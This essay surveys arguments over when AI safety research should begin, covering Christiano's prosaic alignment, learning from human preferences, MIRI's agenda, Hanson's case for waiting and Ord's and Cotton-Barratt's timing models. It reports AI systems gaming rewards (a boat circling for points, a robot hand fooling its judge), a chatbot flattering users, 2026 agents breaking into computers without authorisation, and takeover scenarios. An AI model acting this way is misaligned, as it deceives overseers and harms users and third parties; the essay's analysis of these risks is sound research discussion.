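Scott Alexander defended the same kind of research in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. In an earlier discussion, his readers had compared AI safety to computer hacking, which Alan Turing might have tried to prevent in 1945 by advising people to lock their punch cards in a box. Alexander answered that the present task was to identify problems that affect broad classes of minds, such as everything that learns by reinforcement, and that nobody was proposing to write safety code for an AI in 2075. People with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains will press a button to stimulate them thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else, and Alexander expected a capable enough machine to find its own equivalent. He would have been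 extraordinarily surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal mathematical decision-making.

Even so, he was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible, but more than 95% confident that human-level AI would eventually arrive. He also said the answers found so far were at a much lower technical level than the big questions.

The comparison with 1945 supports Alexander more than his readers realised. That year Shannon completed a secret report on the mathematics of codes, which included a proof that one kind of cipher is unbreakable if the key is random, the same length as the message, and used only once. The proof holds on every computer built since, but it does not protect against stolen passwords or faulty software, which account for much of modern hacking. Someone in 1945 could have proved lasting results about security and still left most of the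 practical problem for others to solve.

This reply assumes two things. The first is that the general theory describes the systems engineers eventually build. Karnofsky's tool, which has no goal of its own, might not have fit the theory. The second is that the builders can use the theory. Shannon's account of chess helped because programmers wrote chess programs line by line and could put his ideas into them.

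### Building AGI with present methods

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI soon afterwards, challenged the second premise in a 2016 essay, *Prosaic AI alignment*. He used "prosaic" AGI to mean a system that copies human abilities but is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. A large neural network might handle the quick judgements people make without reflection. Engineers could connect it to fairly simple mechanisms for memory and attention and train the whole system with some variant of reinforcement learning.

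Christiano thought AGI could possibly be built with existing methods, but did not claim to know that it would be. He thought this possibility deserved special attention, partly because researchers could already study it and partly because such AGI might arrive soon, leaving little time to prepare. He granted that researchers might work several times more efficiently once they had the finished system. But he expected them to learn mostly details from it, so he did not expect it to take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

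Hanson and Christiano disagree most directly about those details. Christiano thinks they speed the work up, while Hanson thinks failure analysis can hardly begin without them. Both could be right about different tasks. A researcher who knows only that a system will learn from rewards can start studying bad rewards, but can't find out why a particular system misreads a particular instruction.

Later events supported Christiano on the broad design. The most capable systems of the following years were large neural networks, and their makers used reinforcement learning to train them further. The transformer was an important new design, but it was still a neural network that learned by adjusting numerical weights. Ng's prediction of "significantly different algorithms" looks weaker as a result, though some researchers still think AGI will need additional ideas.

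### Small versions of the problem

Another answer was to look for the feared behaviour in machines that already existed. Amodei, who had doubted in 2011 that the concepts would apply, co-led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written with Christiano and others. The paper starts from a cleaning robot rather than a superintelligence and describes how bad design could make it go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had specified that vases matter, do something dangerous while experimenting, or behave badly in a building unlike the one where it trained.

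In a simple case of reward tampering, the designers reward a robot whenever it sees no mess. The robot could clean the room, but it could also switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. All of these earn the reward, so a learning program will choose the easiest one it can discover. The designers wanted a clean room but measured what the robot sees, which stops being a reliable measure of cleanliness once the robot can influence it.

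OpenAI published a real case later that year. Its researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. The score came from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players and never finished the race. The program exploited a badly chosen score rather than tampering with the measurement, but in both cases the learner raises the number without doing the task.

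Soares and Fallenstein described an earlier case of this kind, from 2002. The makers of a search program had set it to find a circuit that produces a regular signal. It found one that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers.

Karnofsky expected several benefits from research on such problems. A solution might directly reduce the risk from transformative AI or lead to better techniques, and work on existing systems might also clarify what people should want from any system. For reward tampering, he described the aim as building a learner that pursues a goal in the world that it can observe only indirectly, rather than the signal that stands for it.

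Small versions of the problem give researchers something to test, which MIRI's theory did not. But if the dangerous behaviour emerges only at high levels of ability, as Karnofsky feared, experiments on weak systems may reveal little about it. If it instead appears early and harmlessly, people will receive warnings and can more safely wait for them.

A defender can say that weak systems show the mechanism by which strong ones would do damage. That is reasonable for the boat and the cleaning robot, but it still requires a remedy for the weak system to work on the strong one. Alexander gave a reason to doubt this when he argued that brains with reward centres served animals well for hundreds of millions of years because no animal was clever enough to make heroin. He was arguing against leaving the problem to later trial and error, but his point counts almost as much against relying on experiments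 with weak systems such as the boat.

### If transformative AI comes soon

Karnofsky's point about the next twenty years did not require today's methods to last for a century. Suppose AGI has a one in five chance of arriving within twenty years, and today's work carries over in half of those cases and in one in twenty of the others. The overall chance that the work carries over is then 10% plus 4%, or 14%, and most of it comes from the early cases. Nobody has time to start again in those cases. If AGI takes eighty years, later researchers can probably replace whatever the early ones got wrong, so a funder loses little by planning for the early cases and ignoring the rest.

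This reasoning will not persuade someone who shares Ng's forecast. If the chance of early arrival is one in a hundred, the early cases contribute only half a percentage point. Almost all the remaining value then comes from cases where waiting is fairly safe.

Twenty years is also long enough for the leading methods to change. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through huge numbers of moves and scoring the positions with rules that people had largely designed. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against themselves. Neural networks and reinforcement learning already existed in the 1990s, so a safety researcher could have studied them then, but might well have chosen the methods that were succeeding at the time. Karnofsky's claim that the architecture argument carries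 "substantially less weight" over twenty years seems right, though the argument still carries some.

### Learning from human preferences

Two lines of research allow a rough test of whether early work carried over. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published one of them in June 2017 as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to train a system on goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a number. If the numbers for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

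e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

When R₁ is larger by 1, the chance is 73%. The system then learns by reinforcement to earn a high predicted reward, people compare more clips, and the cycle repeats. The researchers used about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Training on human preferences later worked in systems its inventors had not designed it for. They had tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. The paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture of later language models, appeared in the same month as theirs, so it played no part in the method's design. OpenAI applied the method to language models over the next few years, and in 2022 used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, an earlier model more than a hundred times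 larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach, which became a standard step in making chatbots. The method carried over because it requires only behaviour that people can compare and a system that can learn from a reward.

The method's weakness also carried over to language models. In the 2017 experiments, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the person judging the clips rewarded this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. In both cases the system learned to get approval from the people rating it, which is close to the failure that worried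 people in 2016.

It is debatable whether this counts as safety research done early. The method's inventors worked in safety teams and presented it as a way to reduce the gap between what people want and what they specify. But computer scientists had trained programs on human feedback for years before 2017, and a company selling a chatbot has good reason to make it helpful. The work would hardly have met MIRI's conditions, because ordinary AI research might well have produced it, and it made AI more useful as well as better behaved. It is good evidence that results can carry over to a new architecture, but much weaker evidence that the world would have lacked the method if safety researchers had waited.

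### MIRI's agent foundations

In 2016 MIRI named its agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that it planned to pursue in parallel. The best-known result came that September, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It answers a real question about reasoning with limited computing power, but unlike learning from preferences, it did not become part of how companies train or check language models.

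One reason is that engineers stopped designing the parts that the theory was about. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to help people who would choose how an AI represents the world and makes decisions. The makers of a language model choose a network, the data and a training procedure, and whatever reasoning the model has emerges from training. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, stressed this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing modern AI as something its makers grow. A theorem about ideal reasoning may still be true of such a system, but nobody knows where in the network to apply it. This supports the architecture argument, because even if the problems were general, developers had no way to build the answers into their systems.

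MIRI's leaders thought mainly that alignment research had made too little progress for the years that remained, not that it had started too early. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed soon enough, and gave priority to policy and public communication. The agent foundations researchers left the institute later that year. The 2025 book argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

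### What two cases can show

Learning from preferences carried over to the systems that companies have since released, and this one success is enough to refute the strict claim that nothing carries over. We cannot infer from it how well the method will work on systems much more capable than the people who judge them. Judges who cannot tell a good answer from a merely convincing one will reward both, and the cases of the robot hand and the flattering chatbot suggest that this is a serious difficulty.

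Two cases cannot show how often early work carries over. People remember the 2017 method because it succeeded and MIRI because it was prominent. The preference researchers also ran experiments on existing systems and worked in laboratories that later built the products, while MIRI's theorists did neither. The preference researchers' success may therefore reflect their closeness to practice more than any general truth about architecture. Their method also reached a widely used product in only about five years, far less than the decades that sceptics usually had in mind.

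A fairer test would examine the outcome of every project funded at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's 37 grants of 2015 would be a good sample, since the reviewers chose them before anyone knew which methods would prevail.

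## The argument for waiting: better information and saved resources

Robin Hanson made the fullest case for waiting. Ng could not see where to begin, and the argument from architecture depends on how much early work carries over. Hanson's argument could allow that some of it does, because he was comparing early work with what the same effort might achieve later. He made the argument in an August 2017 blog post and a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, then restated it in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), where he asked readers to tell him what he was missing.

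In the interview he said that AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived, and would at some point deserve a fair amount of effort. But he thought people should wait to work on most problems until they appear in a substantial form, and that anyone who wants to start much earlier on AI has to show why it is an exception. Waiting appealed to him because people will know more later and money they save now will buy more. It also looked safe to him because most failures happen first on a small scale, and the organisations that build AI have their own reasons to keep control of it.

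### Better information and more money

In 2019 nobody knew how future AI systems would fit into the economy, or on what terms people would buy and use them. Hanson expected research to be more productive once people knew this, and especially once they had concrete designs to examine.

Money that a funder saves also grows. At 3% a year above inflation, $1 million becomes about $2.4 million in 30 years and $4.4 million in 50. Over the century or more that Hanson expected, it would grow about nineteenfold. Over ten years it becomes only $1.3 million, so interest is a weak reason to wait if advanced AI may be near.

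The cryptographer Wei Dai drafted a reply to Hanson's 2017 post that month, later published it as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, and debated it with him. Dai pointed out that someone who decides not to work on alignment today does not create additional researchers for the future. A funder can save money, but Dai expected alignment to have plenty of money once the warning signs were clear. He expected the shortage to be of qualified people, as it already was, and thought saved money would do little to relieve it.

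The field spent about $3.3 million in 2015. Suppose, for illustration, that it spends a hundred times as much in 2045, and that an extra dollar then achieves a hundredth of what it did in 2015. A dollar saved in 2015 would have grown to $2.40, so it would achieve about 2.4% of what it could have achieved at the start. To break even, the saver would need better information to make research about 41 times as productive. The returns to research may not fall that steeply, but interest alone is unlikely to make up for spending the money once the field is crowded. Hanson's case for saving therefore rests mainly on better information.

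He also claimed that solving problems is mostly a matter of the total resources people devote to them, not of time. Others in the discussion doubted this. One noted that some sciences had received a thousand times the resources without moving a thousand times as fast. Another thought alignment was like inventing general relativity, which fifty mediocre physicists could not have done in Einstein's place, and which fifty Einsteins would not have done fifty times as fast. A third guessed that in software development

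output = time × log(number of programmers)

By that formula, ten programmers produce as much in thirty years as a thousand do in ten. A well-funded effort that started late could catch up with a small, early one, but it would still need a decade's warning. The same commenter thought Hanson would be right if the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make, because many teams could then try independently. If each of fifty teams has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Nobody knew which description fitted alignment, and different parts of the problem may fit different ones.

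Dai thought the safest approaches to alignment required answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century even if people began at once. His own reason for starting early therefore did not depend on short timelines. Hanson doubted that such answers would be much use and expected more from work on concrete systems once they existed.

### Is later work cheaper?

By 2026 the cost of some alignment research had fallen because AI systems had started to do it, a reason neither man raised in this exchange. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, asked whether language models could help alignment research keep up with their own improvement. In the test problem, a weaker model trains a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that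 this training closes. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and that nine copies of the company's Claude model closed 97% in five. The copies' 800 hours of research cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

In a second study, published in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to correct, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obedience to "jailbreaks" (requests worded to get round a model's rules). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety tests at once without making the model less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures. These methods also worked on a test the agents had not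 used, in simulated conversations that probe for bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the difference is large.

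These results support Hanson. A funder who had saved a researcher's salary in 2017 could have bought much more of this kind of work with it in 2026. They also weaken Dai's point that money would not turn into talent, because Anthropic bought 800 hours of useful research without hiring anyone.

But the agents could work so cheaply because each failure already had a public test that scored it. Someone first had to notice that models flatter their users, describe the behaviour precisely and build a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the early research that Hanson wanted to postpone was largely an attempt to characterise failures.

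Cheap research labour from AI also arrives late, because only quite advanced AI can supply it. If advanced AI is dangerous, a funder who waits for automated researchers will have little time left to use them, and will need some way to check their work. Checking is easier when a score shows whether a fix has worked. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen MIRI's problems partly because people could not safely leave them to a future AI, and success in fixing ten measurable failures is little evidence about problems of that kind.

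### Do small failures come first?

Cars crash often, but each crash is local and kills few people, so engineers could wait for real crashes and study them before deciding how to make cars safer. Hanson told AI Impacts that most things go wrong in this way. He acknowledged exceptions, such as weapons that rival countries would do better to ban by treaty than to build. But he was mostly sceptical that AI would present big problems that people had to coordinate on before seeing any concrete sign of them.

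Steven Byrnes, a physicist who later became an AI safety researcher, answered the interview in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019). He argued that engineers who can reproduce an AI's misbehavior may still not know how to fix it. He imagined AI growing more powerful over ten or twenty years while its accidents get worse. After each accident people suggest many solutions, but some fail, others make the AI less useful, and developers carry on with the more powerful designs. If AGI takes *N* years and the safety research takes *N* + 5, gradual progress and frequent warnings do not prevent the disaster.

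Byrnes also thought that people were already making important choices, because their research was helping to determine which kind of AGI would arrive. He thought it would be far easier to persuade the world to abandon a dangerous line of research decades before it succeeded than after the finished program was on the internet. This is a good reason to begin alignment research early if someone can show in advance that a particular line is dangerous. Hanson doubted that anyone could learn much about such dangers from an abstract description.

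In July and August 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had taken serious unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In one respect, this is what Hanson expected. The failures came from real systems, people could contain them, and developers drew specific lessons. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour to its pre-release checks. In one test, a model has to break into a practice system, but a configuration mistake makes this impossible within the permitted limits. The company also found that biased reasoning, one of the faults it examined, had decreased across its released models, and suspected that changes in training were responsible.

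Other parts of Anthropic's assessment fit Byrnes's reply better. The company could not identify a single root cause, and it learned of misalignment this severe from the incidents themselves, after its audits before release had failed to reveal it. Car makers, by contrast, can usually find the part that failed and test the new one before selling it. Small failures did come before any catastrophe, but that cannot show that a much more capable system's failures will also be small.

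### Owners who want to keep control

Someone who builds an AI loses money if it stops obeying. Hanson argued in 2017 that people already live among firms, cities and nations that are more powerful than any individual and, in a sense, smarter. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep these organisations tolerable, although nobody has designed their motives in detail.

In 2022 Hanson gave the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army might instead stage something like a coup and ignore its owners, but Hanson argued that human managers and generals can do that too, and that societies have ways of dealing with them. He thought that a firm's loss of control mostly hurts the firm. For risks to bystanders, such as those from cars and nuclear plants,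 he thought liability insurance was enough.

Insurance works only up to the amount somebody can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the owners cannot lose more than the company, so their own expected loss is $1 billion, and they have a thousandth as much reason to be careful as the rest of the world. A law could require them to insure against the full amount, but no insurer has $100 trillion, and nobody could make a claim after human extinction. Hanson's answer is convincing for taxis but much less so for the disasters that worried his opponents. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of a linkpost to the 2022 essay complained that Hanson had offered his own argument for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk.

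*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a forum post of March 2023, disputes the comparison between AI and organisations, which Hanson had just repeated in another essay. It accepts that large organisations are somewhat superintelligent, but argues that future AI will be far more intelligent than any of them, so people's modest success in managing groups of humans is poor evidence that they could manage such a system. Hanson replied that the post assumed its conclusion, because an AI becomes that much more intelligent than everything else only after it has raced ahead, and its intelligence at that point cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and stop its earlier growth.

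Another participant offered an explanation that doesn't require superintelligence. Developers in 2023 had no good measure of the qualities that make a model dangerous, and no mechanism to halt training automatically when a model crossed some threshold. Many did not expect a sudden jump, so they had little reason to build one. This is a better reply than the appeal to vast intelligence because it identifies something the owners could not see while the system was still weak. It also identifies work that people could do early, since someone has to develop the measures before owners can use them.

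### Foom as the exception

Hanson agreed that early work would make sense if he expected foom. In this scenario, a small team finds an important improvement to its AI, which helps the team find more improvements. Within hours or months, the system is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. There are no small failures to learn from, competitors and courts have no time to respond, and the system's safety depends on how its makers designed it at the start. Since nobody can predict when or where this would happen, people can only prepare beforehand. Hanson called this "a perfectly plausible argument given that scenario".

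He gave the scenario a low probability because it requires an unusually large jump. He looked in other fields for evidence of lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big jumps. A few papers receive very many citations, but they account for a fairly small share of the total, and the pattern is about the same in every academic field. Records of the best locomotive of each period since about 1800 show fairly steady improvement. He conceded that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

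Large jumps in a narrow area also tend to barely raise a broader average. If an AI becomes ten times better at one of a hundred equally important tasks, its average rises by only 9%. Foom requires one team to find improvements that help with nearly everything. Hanson saw no sign of this in 2022, when the leading machine-learning systems had similar abilities and were improving gradually.

Byrnes answered the point about citations with the Poincaré conjecture, a mathematical claim that nobody could prove for about a century. In 2002 Grigori Perelman, who worked largely alone, announced a proof. He had built on ideas from the 1980s, but until he finished, nobody knew whether those ideas would work or how many steps remained. Citations in mathematics follow the same pattern as in other fields, so the pattern doesn't rule out occasional surprises. The example weakens one piece of Hanson's evidence,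 but it doesn't make foom likely. Perelman's proof surprised other mathematicians but gave him no power over them, and foom also requires the leading team to keep its advantage while everyone else tries to catch up.

Some early work can be justified even if foom is unlikely. One commenter on Dai's post reasoned that if foom has a 50% chance, today's funders should concentrate on it, because if AI develops gradually, funders who are more reluctant will pay once they see the evidence. Hanson did not object to groups with small budgets studying scenarios with correspondingly small chances, but he did object that foom occupied so many of the people who thought seriously about the long-term future.

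By 2022 he was puzzled that many people who rejected foom still treated alignment as urgent. Dai had given four possible reasons:

- Property rights may not survive large differences in ability between humans and AIs, even if no single AI takes over.
- Aligned AI may cost more to design and run, so if unaligned systems come first, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs may take over the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones, leaving too little time to solve the problem.
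- Superintelligent AIs may soon follow human-level ones and could use propaganda, cults or clever arguments to change what people believe and value, even if people keep their property.

Each reason describes how gradual progress could end badly, but it justifies starting work decades ahead only if the remedy takes longer to find than the warning lasts. The second reason comes closest to justifying an early start by itself, because in that case the early systems determine the conditions under which later ones compete. Hanson relied on competition to restrain AI, while Dai expected it to reward whoever left out the expensive safeguards. Another commenter thought both could be partly right, because companies will pay for basic control, without which an AI is useless to them, but basic control may be much easier to achieve than fully human values.

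Hanson allowed one motive for concern besides foom, which was that people today might want to make sure all their successors, including artificial ones, share their values. He replied that every generation has lost control of the future to descendants who thought differently, and that anyone who fears this should try to slow change in general rather than focus on AI. Better information about AI systems would not settle this disagreement, which is about what would count as a loss.

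### Ten to a hundred people and a tracking system

Hanson said that even when it is too soon to work on a problem, a few people should be asking whether the time has come, and they need to know the subject well enough to tell. He suggested ten to a hundred people, and the higher figure would be easier to defend if their research also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory, the study of rational choice.

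His limit was high for the time. At $150,000 a person, the $6.56 million the field spent in 2016 would have paid for about 44 people, so funders could have doubled their spending without exceeding his upper figure. He worried more about the thousands of others who discussed the future and mostly talked about AI. He wanted to see a book on twenty future scenarios, with AI risk as one chapter. Byrnes asked what the other nineteen chapters would be, since he expected AGI to be central to almost any future in which technology keeps advancing.

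Hanson also suggested tracking AI progress to decide when to begin. Experts could list the problems that AI had to solve and note which ones it could handle. When enough of the list was complete, they would announce that it was time to train researchers and seek public support. He had been studying one possible source of data, an American database in which raters had scored about 800 types of job for automation over twenty years. About 25 fairly mundane features of a job, such as the kind of work involved, predicted half of the variation in the scores, and this relationship had hardly changed. A break in the pattern might mean that AI was beginning to matter. But he acknowledged that the data covered actual effects on work, not extreme possibilities, and that most automation had nothing to do with AI research.

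Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would never be an agreed signal to start alignment research. He cited a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish in front of others. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected AI progress to produce plenty of evidence that people could argue about, but no similar signal that would make it socially acceptable to act.

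Yudkowsky also did not think experts could be relied on to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised one. Yudkowsky argued that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered.

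Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he admitted that people had also said "fifty years" and been right. The examples show that expert confidence can fail badly, but not how often it does. The smoke experiment is a better argument against relying on public agreement than against tracking. A funder can act before anyone else agrees, and can write down the trigger in advance to avoid later arguments about what a result means. Yudkowsky similarly said that people who wanted to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when.

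The harder problem is choosing a trigger that leaves enough time. Etzioni had proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum reply, notes that these help only if ample time remains after the canaries collapse. To set his own trigger, Hanson would have needed an estimate of how long alignment research takes. A database of automated jobs would probably give a late signal, because employers take years to adopt new technology. According to a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), people who won't act without an alarm will at best act when it is "too late to help much".

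### False alarms

Early warnings might also do harm. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that the time has come to colonise space, and Hanson expected people to ignore them when that time really comes. Warnings about robots had an even longer history. Decades of false warnings that dangerous AI was about to arrive might make the public pay less attention when the danger was real.

He blamed the way people gave warnings more than the research. An engineer who says that a pipe in a nuclear plant could burst and should be replaced keeps her credibility if the pipe holds, but she loses it if she said the pipe would burst soon. A hundred cautious experts could keep their warnings to what might happen, as he thought computer security experts did, but AI risk also had perhaps 100,000 fans whose claims nobody could control.

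Byrnes replied that nearly everything he had read in favour of safety work carefully said that nobody knew when AGI would come. He admitted, though, that many people who worked on the problem full-time privately thought it fairly likely within ten or twenty years, or at least within their lifetimes. Surveys show no sign of fatigue among AI researchers, whose support for more safety research rose between 2016 and 2024, through years of loud public warnings. But this is only a partial test of Hanson's concern, which was about what would happen if the predicted dates passed without incident. Over the same period, researchers were predicting that advanced AI would arrive sooner.

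### What earlier foresight achieved

If early action against a new technology usually works, Hanson's general rule looks too cautious. The best-known example is Szilárd, who tried to reduce the danger from the nuclear chain reaction after thinking of it in 1933. Katja Grace of AI Impacts checked whether the popular story is true, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilárd was right that chain reactions could work, that a weapon based on them would be thousands of times stronger than any bomb of the day, and that it could matter in the conflict with Germany.

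Szilárd's actions were less successful than his predictions. In 1934, eleven years before the first bomb, he secretly patented the chain reaction. He may have wanted to keep the idea secret or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent achieved neither. Later he persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper and several countries started weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed the German project, but there were also other reasons it fell far behind the American one. In 1939 Szilárd and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee, but it does not seem to have caused the American programme to accelerate later.

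This record fits Hanson's proposal rather well. The patent was Szilárd's earliest step and accomplished least. His campaign for secrecy had more effect, and it came after physicists had discovered fission, when he could name the measurements that were dangerous. But he was ready to act partly because he had been thinking about chain reactions for years, which is what Hanson wanted a small group of trackers to do. One case can't support much more than that, and Ord (2022) advises readers to treat the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map.

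AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for more cases. In 10 to 20 hours of work, it examined 20 leads on people who had acted against a problem a decade or more ahead. It scored them on criteria such as how novel the threat was, how complex a prediction it required, and how little feedback people had while they developed a solution. No new case scored higher than Szilárd's 7.24 out of 10, though Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came close at 7.11. The scores are rough because each case received about half an hour of work.

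The cases differed from AI risk most in how much feedback people got. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had some. Those who prepared for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who planned a mountain fortress against invasion, could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts thought this could mean either that feedback is so common that people who work on AI will get it too, as Hanson expected, or that AI is a rare problem that people must solve at the first attempt. The incidents of 2026 gave developers feedback on the agents they had then. Its usefulness for much more capable systems depends on how similar those systems' failures are.

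## Two models of when safety work is worth most

Hanson mostly compared research done now with research done later. Three years before his blog post, Ord had argued that the better time depends on the kind of work. His July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, deals with threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Owen Cotton-Barratt then built two small mathematical models to account for uncertainty about when the danger will arrive, which Ord's argument had left out.

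### Ord's factors

Nearsightedness is the factor that favours waiting. Ord imagined a woman who thinks AI is the largest threat and spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find out that AI was not the main danger, or that she had worked on the wrong part of it. Ordinary AI researchers might have solved her problem anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than research. Ord didn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thought she had relied on luck more than she needed to. If she had worked later, she would have known more about what was needed.

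He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He did not derive this figure, but several risks together can produce it even if none is more likely than not. Suppose four independent things could each make the research worthless, and each has a 44% chance. The research then escapes all four with a probability of 0.56⁴, or about 10%.

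Four other factors favour early work. Ord called one of them course setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is going in the right direction and correcting it if not. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, more people train for the wrong job every year. Another, self-improvement, covers lasting gains in what a person or an organisation can do. A student who takes a degree early has more years to use it, and an organisation that becomes less likely to collapse benefits every year from then on.

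Growth means work that increases the amount of work done later. Hanson argued for saving money, which buys twice as much labour after two or three decades if invested at a few percent a year. Recruiting people may increase the available labour much faster. Ord expected a movement to grow by 10% a year or more until it had reached the people most naturally interested, and he thought an extra hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may change its values or fall apart.

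The last factor is serial depth. Some research may consist of stages that people must complete in order, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If so, a large team that starts late cannot make up for the lost years. Hanson's critics suspected that this was true of alignment. Ord was less sure of this factor than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

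Ord thought labour spent on growth or course setting in 2014 could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If he was measuring both figures against research done later, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of technical research that year. Both figures are guesses, and Ord said more quantitative work would be valuable.

Ord advised concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks to the decades after that. He thus accepted much of the sceptics' case. Ng said something similar about technical research when he said he could not see how to work on the problem productively. But Ord concluded that people should start other work at once, and he allowed some early technical research for its side effects. It might show whether the danger was credible, persuade academics to take the subject seriously,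 and help with fundraising, since a movement that discusses only abstractions for years will struggle to keep its members.

But the benefits of growth take time to arrive. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes a hundred times larger in about 25 years, but only two and a half times larger in five. Ord expected there to be enough time, because the survey of experts he relied on put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. If AI came after ten years instead, much of the recruiting would not yet have produced results, and hardly anyone would have done the research. In an endnote, Ord credited Cotton-Barratt with pointing out this reason to do direct work early and said the effect could be large.

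### Success and the logarithm of effort

In an essay that preceded his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt looked for a way to estimate the chance of success on problems whose cost is very uncertain. Nobody can estimate, even to within a factor of ten, what it would cost to develop an economically efficient fusion reactor or a concrete description of human values, though people can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop.

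He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. People solve it when their total effort reaches *D*, and not before. Someone who is really ignorant of *D* should not put more than about 30% of the probability on any tenfold range. As an approximation, Cotton-Barratt treated every doubling of effort between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y* as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is then

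chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a problem will cost somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion to solve. This range covers four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The first 25 points cost $9 million and the last 25 cost $9 billion. The value of one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve:

extra chance from one more unit = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

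If total spending will be $10 million, another $1 million adds about one percentage point. If total spending will be $1 billion, it adds about a hundredth of a point. The value of one more unit of work is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* is the total effort. Cotton-Barratt got the same result when he assumed that *D* follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties, so the result does not depend on the exact shape he chose.

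The total includes all the work others will do before the deadline. A researcher in 2015 therefore had to ask how many others would eventually join, which depended on how far away the deadline was.

### Early arrival against late arrival

Cotton-Barratt applied the formula to AI by dividing the future into two periods. Roughly human-level AI might arrive early, within 20 years of 2015, or late, in the 50 years after that. He left out the possibility that it would take longer than 70 years, because current work would then probably matter less. For each period, the value of one more unit of work is

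value = p × n / r

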